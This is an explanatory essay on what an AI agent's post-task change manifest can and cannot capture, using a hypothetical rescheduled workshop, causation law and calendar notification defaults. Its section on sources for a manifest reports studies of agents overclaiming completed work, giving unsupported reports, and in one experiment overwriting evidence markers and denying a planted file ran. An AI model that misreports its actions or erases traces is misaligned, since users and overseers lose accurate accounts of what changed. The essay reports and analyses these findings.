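# Downstream and third-party effects that an AI agent cannot observe

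## What an agent's change record covers and where its view ends

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a user's goal by acting in other computer systems. It might edit a calendar, send an email or pay a bill. Many of these actions cause further changes in places the agent cannot read, such as when a supplier gets the email and alters an order, or a bank posts the charge. An accurate list of the agent's own actions can therefore leave out much of what they caused.

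A change manifest, or manifest for short, is a list of what the agent changed, given to the user after a task. Users depend on it because few of them watch the work as it happens. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that software developers rarely follow each action, and that the agent's report often becomes their main account of what changed. The same is probably true of errands, which people delegate so that they can stop paying attention to them.

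Agents that run errands through their users' own accounts reached a large public in the second half of 2026. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States in September. It can send email, book travel, fill in web forms and negotiate for the user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). OpenAI's rival, Dots, was open only to subscribers on a $100-a-month plan until 2 December, when the company extended it to those paying $20. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026,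 *Dots opens up*) and will soon have their own email addresses. Both companies have a check that comes before the agent acts. US subscribers approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), and a second Meta agent, Sentinel, looks out for things Muse does without approval (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). None of these figures shows how many people let their agent spend money, and because approval comes before an action, it is not evidence of what the action later caused.

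### How an agent acts in other systems

A language model by itself only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model without tools as suggesting a list of steps that a person must carry out. A tool is a named operation, such as "move event", that the agent's software makes available to the model, and a tool call is a request to carry out that operation. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the model receives the user's request and chooses an action. If the action is a tool call, the software runs it and feeds the output back to the model, which then chooses again. The agent sends a request and reads the answer, but the operation itself takes place in the service behind the tool, such as a calendar company's computers, a mail provider or a card processor.

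Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The project's maintainers put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, the application that the user runs is called the host. The host creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server, a program that offers a particular set of tools. The standard example in *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) is a call that contains the name of a weather tool and one argument, "New York". The result contains a line of text with the temperature, and a flag that would be true if the tool had failed. A call to move a meeting has the same structure. The server's developer may define a richer format for the result, but the developer still decides what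 goes into it.

Some actions don't go through such a tool. An agent with a browser clicks and types as a person would, and the result it gets back is whatever page loads next.

### A rescheduled workshop

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the remaining terms, a user asks an agent to move a client workshop from Thursday to Friday. The agent moves the calendar event, which has 12 guests, 4 of them outside the company. It changes the date in the company's customer database, emails the caterer, and pays the caterer's $400 deposit by card. It deletes the public agenda page, which gave the old date. It also schedules a reminder email and starts a $20-a-month trial of a booking tool.

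A direct effect is a change that the agent's operation makes in the system it called, such as the event's new date in the calendar. A downstream effect is a further change that the direct effect sets off, in the same system or another. If the calendar service emailed the guests about the move, those emails would be downstream effects, even though the same company runs the calendar and sends the mail. The chain can continue, for example to a guest who books a different train, and how much of it is attributed to the agent depends on the test used. Downstream effects matter partly because the agent may be unable to undo them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that the consequences of a sent message or a payment may persist whatever the agent does next.

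Many of these effects fall on third parties. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the developer of the model, the deployer that builds and operates the agent around it, and the user. It places the people and service providers the agent deals with outside these roles. Here, a third party is any person or organisation that is neither the user nor the agent's operator. By this definition, both the caterer and the user's colleagues on the guest list are third parties.

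The observable environment is everything the agent, or the software running it, can read during and after the task. The user partly decides how much that includes. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across the apps a user chooses to connect, so the observable environment can be very different for two users of the same product. It also depends on how long the agent runs. An always-on agent with access to the inbox can read a reply that arrives the next morning, but an agent that shuts down when the task ends cannot.

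### Three sources for a manifest

A change record can draw on the agent's own account, the log of its calls, and a comparison of the systems' state before and after the task.

The easiest of these is to ask the agent, and there is now fairly good evidence on how far to trust the answer. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five kinds of file review and checked each final response against the agent's record of tool calls. In 67.9% of runs the agent had not looked at every file, even on a lenient standard that counted a file once a single distinctive line of it had come up. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading response. In about half of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in roughly another quarter it didn't mention the gap. None of the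 twelve models belongs to OpenAI's current GPT-6 series, so current rates may differ.

Yang and colleagues examined real work instead of set tasks. Of 435 reports by coding agents, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. That count includes faulty technical explanations, so it probably overstates how often a plain statement such as "I changed this file" would be wrong. In one case, an agent added code to repair a database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the edit's effect was false, and this was discovered only when the user checked.

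Both studies concern coding, and a six-step errand is surely easier to report than a long file review. Still, users complain of the same fault in agents more generally. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 679 reports (10.3%) were of agents misstating what they had done.

The log of calls avoids this weakness because ordinary software writes it as the calls go out. The Model Context Protocol recommends that client applications log tool use for audit. A reader who can see both a call and its result can catch what *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, calls a "state false report". For example, an email tool returns a failure, but the agent tells the user that the message was sent.

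But an entry in the log ends with the service's answer. A successful result for the calendar change shows that the calendar service accepted it, but the entry omits anything the service did afterward unless the result includes it. MCP does let a server attach hints to a tool, including one that marks it as destructive and another that marks it as reaching an "open world" of outside entities. On the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can give false hints and that clients must distrust them unless they trust the server. Even a true hint describes the tool in general. A user might learn from it that the email tool reaches outsiders, but not what this particular email led to.

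In a comparison of state, the agent's software reads a system before and after the task and lists the differences. Researchers already score agents in a related way, by comparing the end state with an expected one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe two such tests: AgentBench compares a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database table with that of the correct table, and WebArena checks the final state of a web environment against the expected outcome. A comparison is useful for a manifest because it can catch changes that don't appear in any call, such as a field that the calendar service updated by itself. However, it also picks up edits that other people made between the two readings, and it misses any change that was made and undone in that time.

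*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes experiments in which a planted file could run as a side effect of an agent's own commands and leave a marker behind. The file ran in 62 trials. In ten of them, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end, so the final state no longer clearly showed what had run. Only 13 of the 62 agent reports mentioned the security issue, and one denied that the file had run, although the audit log showed 19 executions. Independent histories of the file system settled each case. The experimenters could collect those histories because the agents worked in an environment set up for the purpose, but nobody outside the catering firm has a similar record of its order book.

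Comparing the three sources can correct errors in each, and for a short task I expect a manifest built from all three to be nearly accurate about the agent's own calls.

The agent's account, the log, and the comparison cannot correct one another about effects outside the observable environment, because all three depend on what other systems return to the agent. The account is based on the results the agent received and its guesses. The log stores those same results. The comparison needs readings, and each reading requires a request to a service that has to grant access.

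The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this limit explicit with the design principle that servers should not be able to "see into" other servers. The rule protects users, since a booking tool has no reason to read the customer database. It also means that only the host can combine results from different servers, and the host has only what each server returned. Connecting another account widens the agent's view but does not make it complete. With access to the user's inbox, the agent could read a reply from the caterer but still could not see the caterer's order book.

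### The manifest that the call log yields

If every call in the workshop case succeeds and the agent's software keeps an accurate log, the log comes to six lines in plain language.

| Line | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Moved the calendar event "Client workshop" (12 guests) from Thursday to Friday | Event updated |
| (b) | Changed the workshop date in the customer database to Friday | Record saved |
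| (c) | Emailed the caterer about the new date | Message accepted |
| (d) | Paid a $400 deposit by card | Payment approved |
| (e) | Deleted the public agenda page | Page deleted |
| (f) | Scheduled a reminder email; started a $20-a-month trial of a booking tool | Reminder scheduled; trial active |

All six lines are true, and a user could reasonably take them for the whole story. Each leaves a question open that a finished manifest would have to put in front of the user:

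- (a) Did the calendar service tell the guests, including the four outside the company, about the new day?
- (b) Which other systems act when the workshop date in the customer database changes?
- (c) Can the caterer deliver on Friday?
- (d) Whose records, besides the card processor's, now include the $400?
- (e) Does a copy of the agenda, with Thursday still on it, survive anywhere a client might find it?
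- (f) What will the reminder and the trial go on to do after the agent has finished the task?

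## Which consequences count as effects of the agent's action

The questions that the workshop's log leaves open lead to others. If the caterer agrees to Friday, another client may lose that slot and hire a different caterer, who may then need extra staff. A manifest that listed every such effect would never end, so its author needs a rule for where to stop.

Philosophers faced the same problem in deciding what a person has done. In an example from Joel Feinberg, which Fockner (2013) discusses in *What is the accordion effect?*, Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can correctly say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul and that he killed him. Feinberg called this the accordion effect because a description of what someone did can stretch to include distant results or shrink to leave them out. Donald Davidson later summarized it as "an agent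 causes what his actions cause". For Davidson, Peter performs one action, the movement of his hand, and each sentence describes that movement in terms of a different result.

A line in a manifest can likewise describe an action by its immediate or more distant results. "Emailed the caterer", "moved the catering to Friday" and "cost another client their caterer" could all describe one call to the email tool. The mail service's response is enough evidence for "emailed the caterer", but "moved the catering to Friday" is true only if the caterer agreed, which the log doesn't show. The coding agent with the failed database repair made this mistake when it described its edit by a result that never happened. It is safer to describe each action by its most immediate result and put any more distant result on its own line, with its own evidence. This doesn't determine how many lines the manifest should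 have.

### Three places to stop

There are three plausible tests for whether an event belongs in the manifest:

- But-for causation: the event would not have happened if the agent had not carried out the operation.
- Automatic production: the operation led to the event entirely through physical processes and software, with no one's free decision in between.
- Foreseeability: a competent person in the agent's position, knowing what the agent could have known when it acted, would have expected an event of that kind.

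Courts use versions of all three to decide who must answer for a harm, and their experience shows where each one fails.

### Why but-for causation never ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is appealing because it checks whether an action made any difference, but almost everything makes a difference to something. In the entry's example, England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on oxygen in the air, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity, though few people would call any of these a cause of the victory.

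The test also sets no limit on how far forward a chain of consequences can run. Suppose a workshop guest changes her train, a stranger takes the seat she gave up, and the stranger meets a future business partner on the journey. None of this would have happened if the workshop had been on Thursday, so all of it passes the test. In the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Tony Honoré describes a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child who is born later commits a murder. The doctor's failure was necessary for the murder, but no one would hold the doctor responsible for it.

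The test also depends on what would have happened otherwise, and there may be several possibilities. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a person who destroys a ship's life preserver before a sailor falls overboard and drowns. To apply the test, a court has to guess what would have happened if the person had not destroyed it. The sea might have wrecked the life preserver anyway, or nobody might have thrown it in time.

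The but-for test sometimes leaves out effects. Suppose a colleague of the user emailed the caterer about Friday at the same moment as the agent. Either email would have been enough to move the booking, so neither was necessary, and the test implies that neither moved it. Courts reject this conclusion when two fires join and burn down a house that either could have destroyed alone. One repair, known as the NESS test, counts an action as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Both emails meet this standard, which is also the right result for a manifest, because a user who withdrew only the agent's email would not get Thursday back.

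### When someone else decides

H.L.A. Hart and Honoré proposed that the chain of effects from an action ends at another person's free choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their view, a cause must at least be a necessary condition of the result, or a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for it (the NESS test). Of the conditions that qualify, only voluntary, informed human actions and abnormal coincidences are causes, and the rest are background. Such an action causes a result only if no other voluntary action or coincidence comes between them. For example, if a man lights the fuse of a bomb, the fuse goes out, and a passer-by relights it for fun, standard legal doctrine holds that the man did not cause the resulting death.

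Ordinary language treats choices in a similar way. We can often redescribe an action to include its results, which Feinberg called the accordion effect, but this often fails when the result is another person's action. Fockner notes that causing someone to move a finger is not the same as moving that person's finger. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, also finds support in experimental psychology for abnormality and choice, the two principles that Hart and Honoré relied on. So a user reading a manifest would probably find it natural for the list of the agent's actions to end at the caterer's decision.

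Court decisions fit the principle less well. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses the usual legal formula, that a "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention breaks the causal chain, and several rulings that are hard to reconcile with it. When a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer's shot kills the hostage, the officer's decision to fire does not break the chain. Yet the House of Lords treated a drug user's decision to inject himself as free enough to break it.

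The word "informed" also causes problems. *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) is the third Court of Appeal judgment in a murder case in which the victim knowingly drank whisky. The trial judge had told the jury that giving the victim the drink could be a cause of death unless he knew it was meant to kill him. A similar, though far less serious, problem can arise when an agent runs an errand. If the agent gives the caterer the wrong date, the caterer's decision rests on the agent's mistake, and a manifest that attributed the consequences to the caterer's free choice would mislead the user.

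The legal doctrine is also narrower than the automatic-production test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for it to apply, the person who intervenes must act independently of any motive that the first person supplied, and usually with serious fault. The caterer meets neither condition, because they turn the other client away in response to the agent's email and do nothing wrong by doing so. A court could therefore trace the lost booking back to the email, even though a manifest limited to automatic effects would leave it out. The difference makes sense because the court is deciding whom to hold responsible, whereas the manifest's author is deciding what the agent can report as having happened.

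### The ramification problem

To list automatic effects, the author has to know which processes will run after a call. In artificial intelligence, the difficulty of writing down an action's indirect effects is called the ramification problem.

The ramification problem arose in programs that planned by logic. These programs used a description of each action that stated when the action was possible and what it changed. In a standard example, a suitcase has two latches, and its lid springs open when both are up, so lifting the left latch opens the suitcase only if the right one is already up. A programmer could write that into the description of "lift the left latch", but would then have to add any further effects of the open lid, and revise every description whenever someone changed the suitcase.

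A programmer can write less by stating a general rule, "if both latches are up, the case is open", and letting the program work out the consequences. But once the left latch goes up, the program could satisfy the rule just as well by concluding that the right latch has dropped and the case is still shut. The programmer therefore also has to specify that the latches move the lid and that the lid doesn't move the latches.

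An agent's software could work out part of a manifest in this way. For example, given a rule that the calendar service emails guests when an event moves and notifications are on, it could infer from the agent's call that emails would go out. This would work well for documented features of widely used services. It would work less well for the customer database in the workshop case, where the user's company may have set up automations that nobody described to the agent. The manifest would omit the effects of any such automations, even if the software reasoned perfectly from the rules it had.

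### Remoteness and foresight

Lawyers call a consequence too remote when it is too far removed from an action for the person who acted to be held responsible for it. Some of the limits they have set are openly practical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "first house rule", under which a railroad whose sparks burned a whole town had to pay only for the houses that the sparks lit directly. Its defenders said it protected a young industry from ruin. A manifest could use a similar rule and stop at the first system the agent called. That would be easy to apply, but it would leave out the calendar's emails if another company's service sent them, and the user would have no reason to care which service did.

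The best-known modern limit comes from the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* after the ship. Furnace oil from the ship spread across a bay and later caught fire, damaging a dock. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Under an earlier English decision, *Polemis*, that would have been no defence. There, a board fell into a ship's hold and struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the ship burned. The charterers had to pay because the fire was a direct result of carelessness, even though no one could have expected the spark.

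The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that responsibility depends on "the foresight of the reasonable man". It added that people should not escape liability for indirect damage if they could have foreseen the events that led to it. A foreseeability test can therefore include effects that follow from the caterer's decision, which a test of automatic production excludes. But it excludes the *Polemis* fire, which was automatic once the board fell.

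### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four events that might follow from the workshop's new date.

| Event | But-for | Automatic | Foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar service emails a guest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The caterer reads the agent's email and turns away another client | Yes | No | Yes, in general terms |
| A stranger finds an old copy of the agenda | Depends on the alternative | No | Yes |
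| The caterer's own AI agent reads the email and turns away the client | Yes | Disputed | Yes, with less confidence |

The calendar email is easy. If the service sent it because the event moved, it belongs in the manifest under any of the tests.

A competent assistant would expect a caterer who commits to Friday to refuse other work that day, but could not name the client who would be turned away. Legal theorists disagree about whether the specific harm has to be foreseeable or only its type. A foreseeable type of harm is enough for a manifest. A user who reads in the manifest that the caterer may turn down other Friday work would know that moving the workshop back to Thursday could now cost the caterer money.

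In the case of the old agenda, the oddest of the four, the but-for test gives opposite answers depending on which alternative one imagines. If the agent had left the public page alone, the stranger would still have read "Thursday" there, so the deletion didn't cause the mistake. If the agent had corrected the page, the stranger would have read "Friday" and avoided the mistake. The mistake also didn't follow automatically from the deletion, because the deletion didn't create the copy and the stranger had to go looking for it. Anyone familiar with the web would expect copies to survive, but a court normally considers foreseeability only after finding factual causation, so it might never reach that question here. The manifest should still mention that copies may survive, since a user who reads "page deleted" may well assume that the old date is gone.

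The last case has the same outcome as the caterer's refusal, but software made the choice. Hart and Honoré's principle concerns the choices of persons, so read literally, it would make the refusal an automatic effect when the caterer uses an agent and a free decision when a human reads the mail. That seems arbitrary. Automatic effects are safe to report because a fixed rule produces them. An agent built on a language model may answer the same email differently on different days, so its response belongs with human reactions. A booking system that blocks Friday whenever a valid order arrives follows a fixed rule, so its effects are automatic.

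### Agency law and third parties

Agency law already covers people who act for others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the definition of agency in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, a principal agrees that an agent, under the principal's control, will have power to affect the principal's legal relations. Agency usually involves three parties, because the agent deals with someone outside the relationship.

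Desai and Riedl argue against some legal scholars' proposal to treat software agents as human agents. They regard AI agents as software and read agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, including agents that exceed their authority and confusion about what third parties know. They also find that computer science has no counterpart to an agent's duty of loyalty. They want agents to explain their actions well enough for users to see when and how to reverse them.

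The Restatement's definition points to an effect that comparing computer records could miss. An email from the agent telling the caterer to go ahead on Friday may commit the user to pay for Friday, even if no record changes. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who honoured the wrong prices that the owner's AI tools had quoted to customers. Whether a particular message binds the user is a legal question that the manifest's author can't settle, but the author can quote the promise in the manifest so that the user knows what the caterer has in writing.

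Legal responsibility differs from a record of effects in other ways too. According to Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers, for instance, pay for harm their employees cause, and a burglar hurt while breaking a window may get no compensation. Listing an event in a manifest should not count as an admission of fault, nor should leaving it out count as a defence.

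The Privy Council excluded hindsight because it thought it unjust to hold people liable for what they could not have foreseen. That reason does not apply to a manifest, so its author need not ignore what became known after the action. If the caterer has already refused Friday when the agent writes the manifest, the agent includes the refusal, even if no one expected it.

Companies may find this separation hard to keep. A warning that the caterer might turn away other clients could later help someone argue that the loss was foreseeable, so a cautious legal department might want it removed. If companies decided before any task began which kinds of reaction to mention, such warnings would be harder to remove quietly.

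### A layered rule

The cases suggest listing an action's automatic effects, naming the foreseeable reactions as possibilities, and leaving out the rest. The argument for this rule has four premises.

1. A manifest is there to help the user decide what to do next, such as check a booking, warn a guest or undo a change.
2. Automatic effects follow from the agent's call without anyone else's decision, so the user may have no other way of hearing about them. The author can report them as facts where there is evidence that they happened.
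3. People's reactions are often still open when the agent finishes. Reporting them as facts would claim too much, but leaving them out would hide things that the user could check with a phone call.
4. Nobody can list in advance the events that no competent person would expect, and a manifest padded with guesses would bury the lines that matter.

In the workshop case, the calendar service's emails would count as effects if there is evidence that the service sent them. The caterer's possible refusal and the surviving agenda would count as possible effects, and the stranger on the train would not be included.

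The argument depends heavily on the premise about the manifest's purpose, which doesn't hold for every reader. An investigator looking into a loss might want far more of the chain of effects, and so might the client whom the caterer turned away. The premise about automatic effects needs care where the author knows a rule but has no evidence that it ran. The author should then write "the calendar normally emails guests", and change it to "the calendar emailed the guests" only after something confirms that it did.

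The rule's most serious weakness is that an unforeseen harm may be what the user most needs to know about. In *Polemis*, the one consequence that nobody could have expected was the loss of the ship. The client whom the caterer turned away might also be the user's largest customer, or the new date in the customer database might set off a forgotten automation that cancels a contract. In either case, that harm would matter more to the user than the rest of the manifest.

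This objection can be partly answered. The author includes anything learned before writing the manifest and can add later discoveries. Because the standard is what a competent person would expect, an agent can't excuse an omission by saying it never considered the possibility. For harms that remain unknown, the manifest can at least record what someone would need to trace them, such as the text and time of each message and the old value of each changed field. If the angry customer calls next week, the user can find the email that prompted the call.

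But no stopping rule can make an author list something they neither know nor suspect. The layered rule may make such omissions more misleading, because a careful list of possibilities can leave the user thinking that the author has ruled out everything else.

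## Notifications and invitations sent by ordinary edits

When the agent moved the workshop, it asked the calendar service only for a new date. Whether any guest received a notification depended on a default in the tool, the guests' calendar software and settings other people had chosen.

### How an edit turns into a message

Calendars, document editors, issue trackers and chat services keep lists of people alongside their contents. A calendar event has guests, a shared document has people with access, and an issue (an entry for a bug or a task) has watchers, who receive updates about it. A comment can also mention someone by name. When an edit arrives, the service saves it and applies its notification rules to the people on the list. The rules often depend on what changed, because a new date matters more to guests than a new colour. They also depend on any instruction sent with the edit,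 and on the organisation's or each recipient's settings. The rules determine who is notified, how (such as by email, a phone alert or a mark inside the app) and when, which may be immediately or in a daily summary.

The agent usually controls only the instruction, and some tools don't let it control even that. Services also tend to respond to the agent's call once they have saved the edit, without waiting for the messages to go out.

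### Google Calendar's two defaults

If an agent edits a Google Calendar event without specifying whether to notify guests, the documented default depends on the interface it uses. The Google Calendar API, which other software has used for years, sends no notifications. The MCP server for agents, which Google made generally available on 24 November 2026, emails every guest.

The Google Calendar API's sendUpdates setting controls which guests are notified of an edit. According to Google's *Events* reference for changing an event, it accepts "all", "externalOnly" (only guests who don't use Google Calendar) and "none". It replaced an older yes-or-no setting that defaults to no, although Google cautions that "some emails might still be sent" even then. Google's *Events* reference for creating an event gives the same default and caution for sendUpdates itself. Google doesn't identify which emails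 these are. An agent that leaves the setting alone can expect that guests won't be emailed, but Google's documentation doesn't support a statement in a manifest that "no guest received an email".

For the MCP tool that updates events, Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists three notification levels, NONE, EXTERNAL_ONLY and ALL, with ALL as the default. A table further down instead lists an "unspecified" level as the default and adds that its effect depends on the action. The two statements are compatible if "unspecified" means ALL for an update. The reference gives the tool for creating events the same default. It would be safer for the agent's software to set the level explicitly on every call, so that the log at least records what the agent requested.

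Both tools return the event record, which includes the title, the times, when the event was last changed, and each guest's address and response. It has no field for who was notified, so an agent can't tell from the record whether any emails went out. The tool is labeled as not reaching outside entities, but an agent can't use that label to determine whether the four guests from other companies were notified.

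The difference in defaults may soon affect more people. From 1 February 2027, Google will require outside companies' agents to use its MCP servers or its command-line tool, while agents that a company runs internally may keep using the API. If a developer moves an agent to the MCP server and changes nothing else, edits that used to notify no one could start sending emails to every guest.

Google's server can also request the user's approval before a sensitive action, and *Configure the Calendar MCP server* gives changes to shared events as an example. The agent's software and company policy determine whether the user sees the request. The request would be a good place to show the guest list and the notification level, since the agent may be unable to find out afterward who received an email.

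When a program deletes an event through the API, a successful response is empty, according to Google's *Events* reference for deletion. The API again sends no notifications by default, with the same caution about stray emails. An example in Google's *MCP Reference* from the preview period passes only the event's ID to the MCP delete tool, and Google directs agents to a different tool for cancelling or declining a meeting.

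Independent developers have also built calendar tools on top of the API, and these tools differ in whether they notify guests. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the code of two deletion tools. One, *calendar-delete-event*, always has Google notify every guest, and its inputs give the agent no control over this. The other, *delete_event*, passes no instruction, so Google's default of not notifying guests applies. Two logs could therefore show nearly identical calls, each with an event ID and a calendar ID, even though one call sent cancellations to 12 people and the other probably sent none. The manifest's author needs the tool's code or good documentation of it to tell them apart.

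### Why switching notifications off can do harm

An agent's developer might suppress the emails and so have fewer effects to report. This does little harm to guests who use Google Calendar. Google's *Create events* guide explains that a new event appears on every guest's main Google calendar and that the notification setting controls only the email. Later changes reach those calendars in the same way.

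Guests who don't use Google Calendar may depend on the email to update their calendars. It has a calendar file attached, which their software can read to add or move the entry. In October 2018, Google acknowledged that some calendar systems didn't update event details without an email, which sometimes left guests with old information. It announced that guests who don't use Google Calendar would from then on always get an email when someone created, changed or deleted an event. The "don't send" option that people see when they edit an event would apply only to guests on Google Calendar.

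The API kept an option to turn off all notifications, which Google described in that month's release notes as useful when a company copies old events into a new system. But in *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, Google warns that this option, "none", can have "significant adverse effects", including events not syncing to external calendars and some users losing events altogether.

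Google gives this warning for creating events but not in the reference for changing them, though the cause it described in 2018 applies to both. If the agent moves the workshop with notifications off, a client whose calendar depends on the email will probably still see it on Thursday. The manifest would have no emails to list, and the client would come on the wrong day. The "externalOnly" setting avoids most of this because it emails only the guests whose calendars may need it.

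### Microsoft's calendar

Microsoft's *Update event* reference lists the properties that a program can change, and none of them controls notifications. What Microsoft sends depends on the edit:

- If the program changes only the list of attendees, Microsoft sends an update only to the attendees who changed.
- If it removes someone who belongs to a distribution list on the invitation, every attendee gets an update.
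- If it changes a recurring series in which someone has already edited individual meetings, Microsoft sends one email for the series and another for each edited meeting. A weekly meeting with three edited dates would produce four emails.

The reference doesn't describe what happens after a simple change of date. According to Microsoft's *Sending meeting updates with REST calendar sharing feature in legacy Outlook*, a help page for an older Mac program, all attendees receive such a change. Developers describe the same behaviour in the programming interface. In *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, a request on Microsoft's community forum, one developer asks for a way to stop the email that each new or updated event triggers. Nylas, which sells a single interface to several calendar services, tells its customers that they can't switch off notifications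 for Microsoft calendars.

Even the people who support these products can get the rules wrong. In a thread on Nylas's forum, *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*, support first answered that guests on Google Calendar would usually get a calendar notification and no email. The developer who had asked then tested several combinations of Google accounts, and every guest, including those at the organizer's own company, got an email with a calendar file attached. A Nylas support engineer then confirmed that result. For a tool that many users will rely on, inviting a few test accounts and checking their inboxes is worth the effort, because the result is better evidence than a prediction from the documentation.

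A guest may not see an email that arrives. Petri's *Exchange Online Calendar Auto-Processing Vexes Some Users* describes how Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, handles updates to meetings. For many changes, it updates the guest's calendar and moves the notice to Deleted Items. By default, it shows the notice if the location has changed or the meeting starts within 15 minutes. Only the guest's organisation can alter this default. Exchange Online always shows notices of a new date or time, and it shows every notice to guests who haven't responded to the invitation. The article is several years old, and the details may have changed. Under these rules, a guest would see the notice about Friday, but if the agent had only pasted a new agenda into the event, most guests on Exchange Online would never have noticed the email.

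### Documents, issue trackers and chat

Other everyday tools also send messages, each with its own defaults. When a program shares a Google Drive file with a person or a group, Google emails them unless the program turns the message off. In Google Docs, typing an @ sign and a colleague's address in a comment normally emails the comment to that colleague. An agent that edits a document and leaves a comment for its owner may therefore have sent an email without calling an email tool.

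Jira, a widely used issue tracker, emails an issue's watchers by default when a program edits the issue, and only an administrator can suppress this. On GitHub, where programmers share code and track bugs, mentioning someone notifies them and, by default, subscribes them to the whole conversation, so they also get notices of later comments by other people.

Slack, a team chat service, alerts people by default to direct messages and mentions of their name, but not to every post in a channel. If an agent announces the new workshop date in a channel of 300 people, Slack may not alert anyone. If the agent adds "@channel", Slack will try to alert everyone in the channel who hasn't muted such alerts. All 300 can read the post either way. The result returned to the agent shows that Slack accepted the message but doesn't list the people it alerted.

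### One address, many readers

An email lists its recipients in two places. The header, which readers see, contains the To and Cc lines. The envelope is the list of addresses that the sending server gives the receiving server before transmitting the message, and servers use it to determine where to deliver the email. A blind copy works because the recipient's address is on the envelope but not in the header that the others see.

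A distribution list, an address that stands for a group, makes it even harder for the agent to know who receives its message. Suppose the agent writes to workshop-team@client.example. When the message leaves the user's mail provider, both the header and the envelope show only that address. The client's server looks up the list's 200 members and sends the message on with their addresses on new envelopes, but the header still shows a single address. One of the 200 may be another list, or an address that forwards to a different company. Under the internet's mail standard, the list's server also replaces the return address on the envelope with the list manager's. If a member's mailbox no longer exists, the failure notice goes to the manager and the agent never sees it.

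*The Reply-All That Wasn't*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, opens with a user asking an agent to tell one colleague that a job was done. The agent picked the address of the colleague's team. An internal update with a frank line about whether a customer would renew reached 40 inboxes, including one belonging to that customer. The post doesn't name the company, so it is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. It recommends that ordinary software look up each address in the company's directory before the agent sends anything, and that the user confirm any large group. It also recommends logging how many recipients the agent intended and how many the message reached.

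These are sensible precautions for lists in the user's own company, where they would also reduce the chance of a mail storm. They work less well for a client's list, because the sender sees only one address and no system the agent can read shows how many people receive mail through it. The agent could accurately record "sent to 1 address, number of readers unknown", but it would be guessing if it wrote "sent to 1 person".

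### Who hears that the workshop has moved

Suppose the user's company and the eight colleagues on the guest list use Google Calendar, and the agent moved the event with Google's MCP tool. The table shows what should happen at each notification level, based on Google's documentation.

| Guest | Calendar entry | Email at ALL | Email at EXTERNAL_ONLY | Email at NONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight colleagues | Moves by itself | Yes | No | No |
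| Outside guest who uses Google Calendar | Moves by itself | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Outside guest who uses another calendar | May move only after an email arrives | Yes | Yes | No, and the entry may stay on Thursday |

Google's only description of the MCP tool's option, "External attendees only", is unclear. "External" could mean guests who don't use Google Calendar, which is how Google defines the matching option in the API, or it could mean everyone outside the company.

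If the agent left the level at its default, all 12 guests should have received an email, and at least eight of them should also have seen the entry move. The agent can't tell which rows the four outside guests belong in. A company can run Google's services under its own domain name, so an address such as dana@client.example doesn't show which calendar Dana uses.

Before the call, the agent can read the guest list, choose the notification level and, if it has access to the company's directory, look up who is on an internal list. But the guest list may not be the whole audience. Google lets guests invite others by default, and a guest can say she is bringing two more people without naming them. A program that uses the API can also cap the number of guests in a response, and if the event exceeds that cap, Google returns only the participant's own entry. An agent that reads such a response could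 mistake a 12-person workshop for a private appointment.

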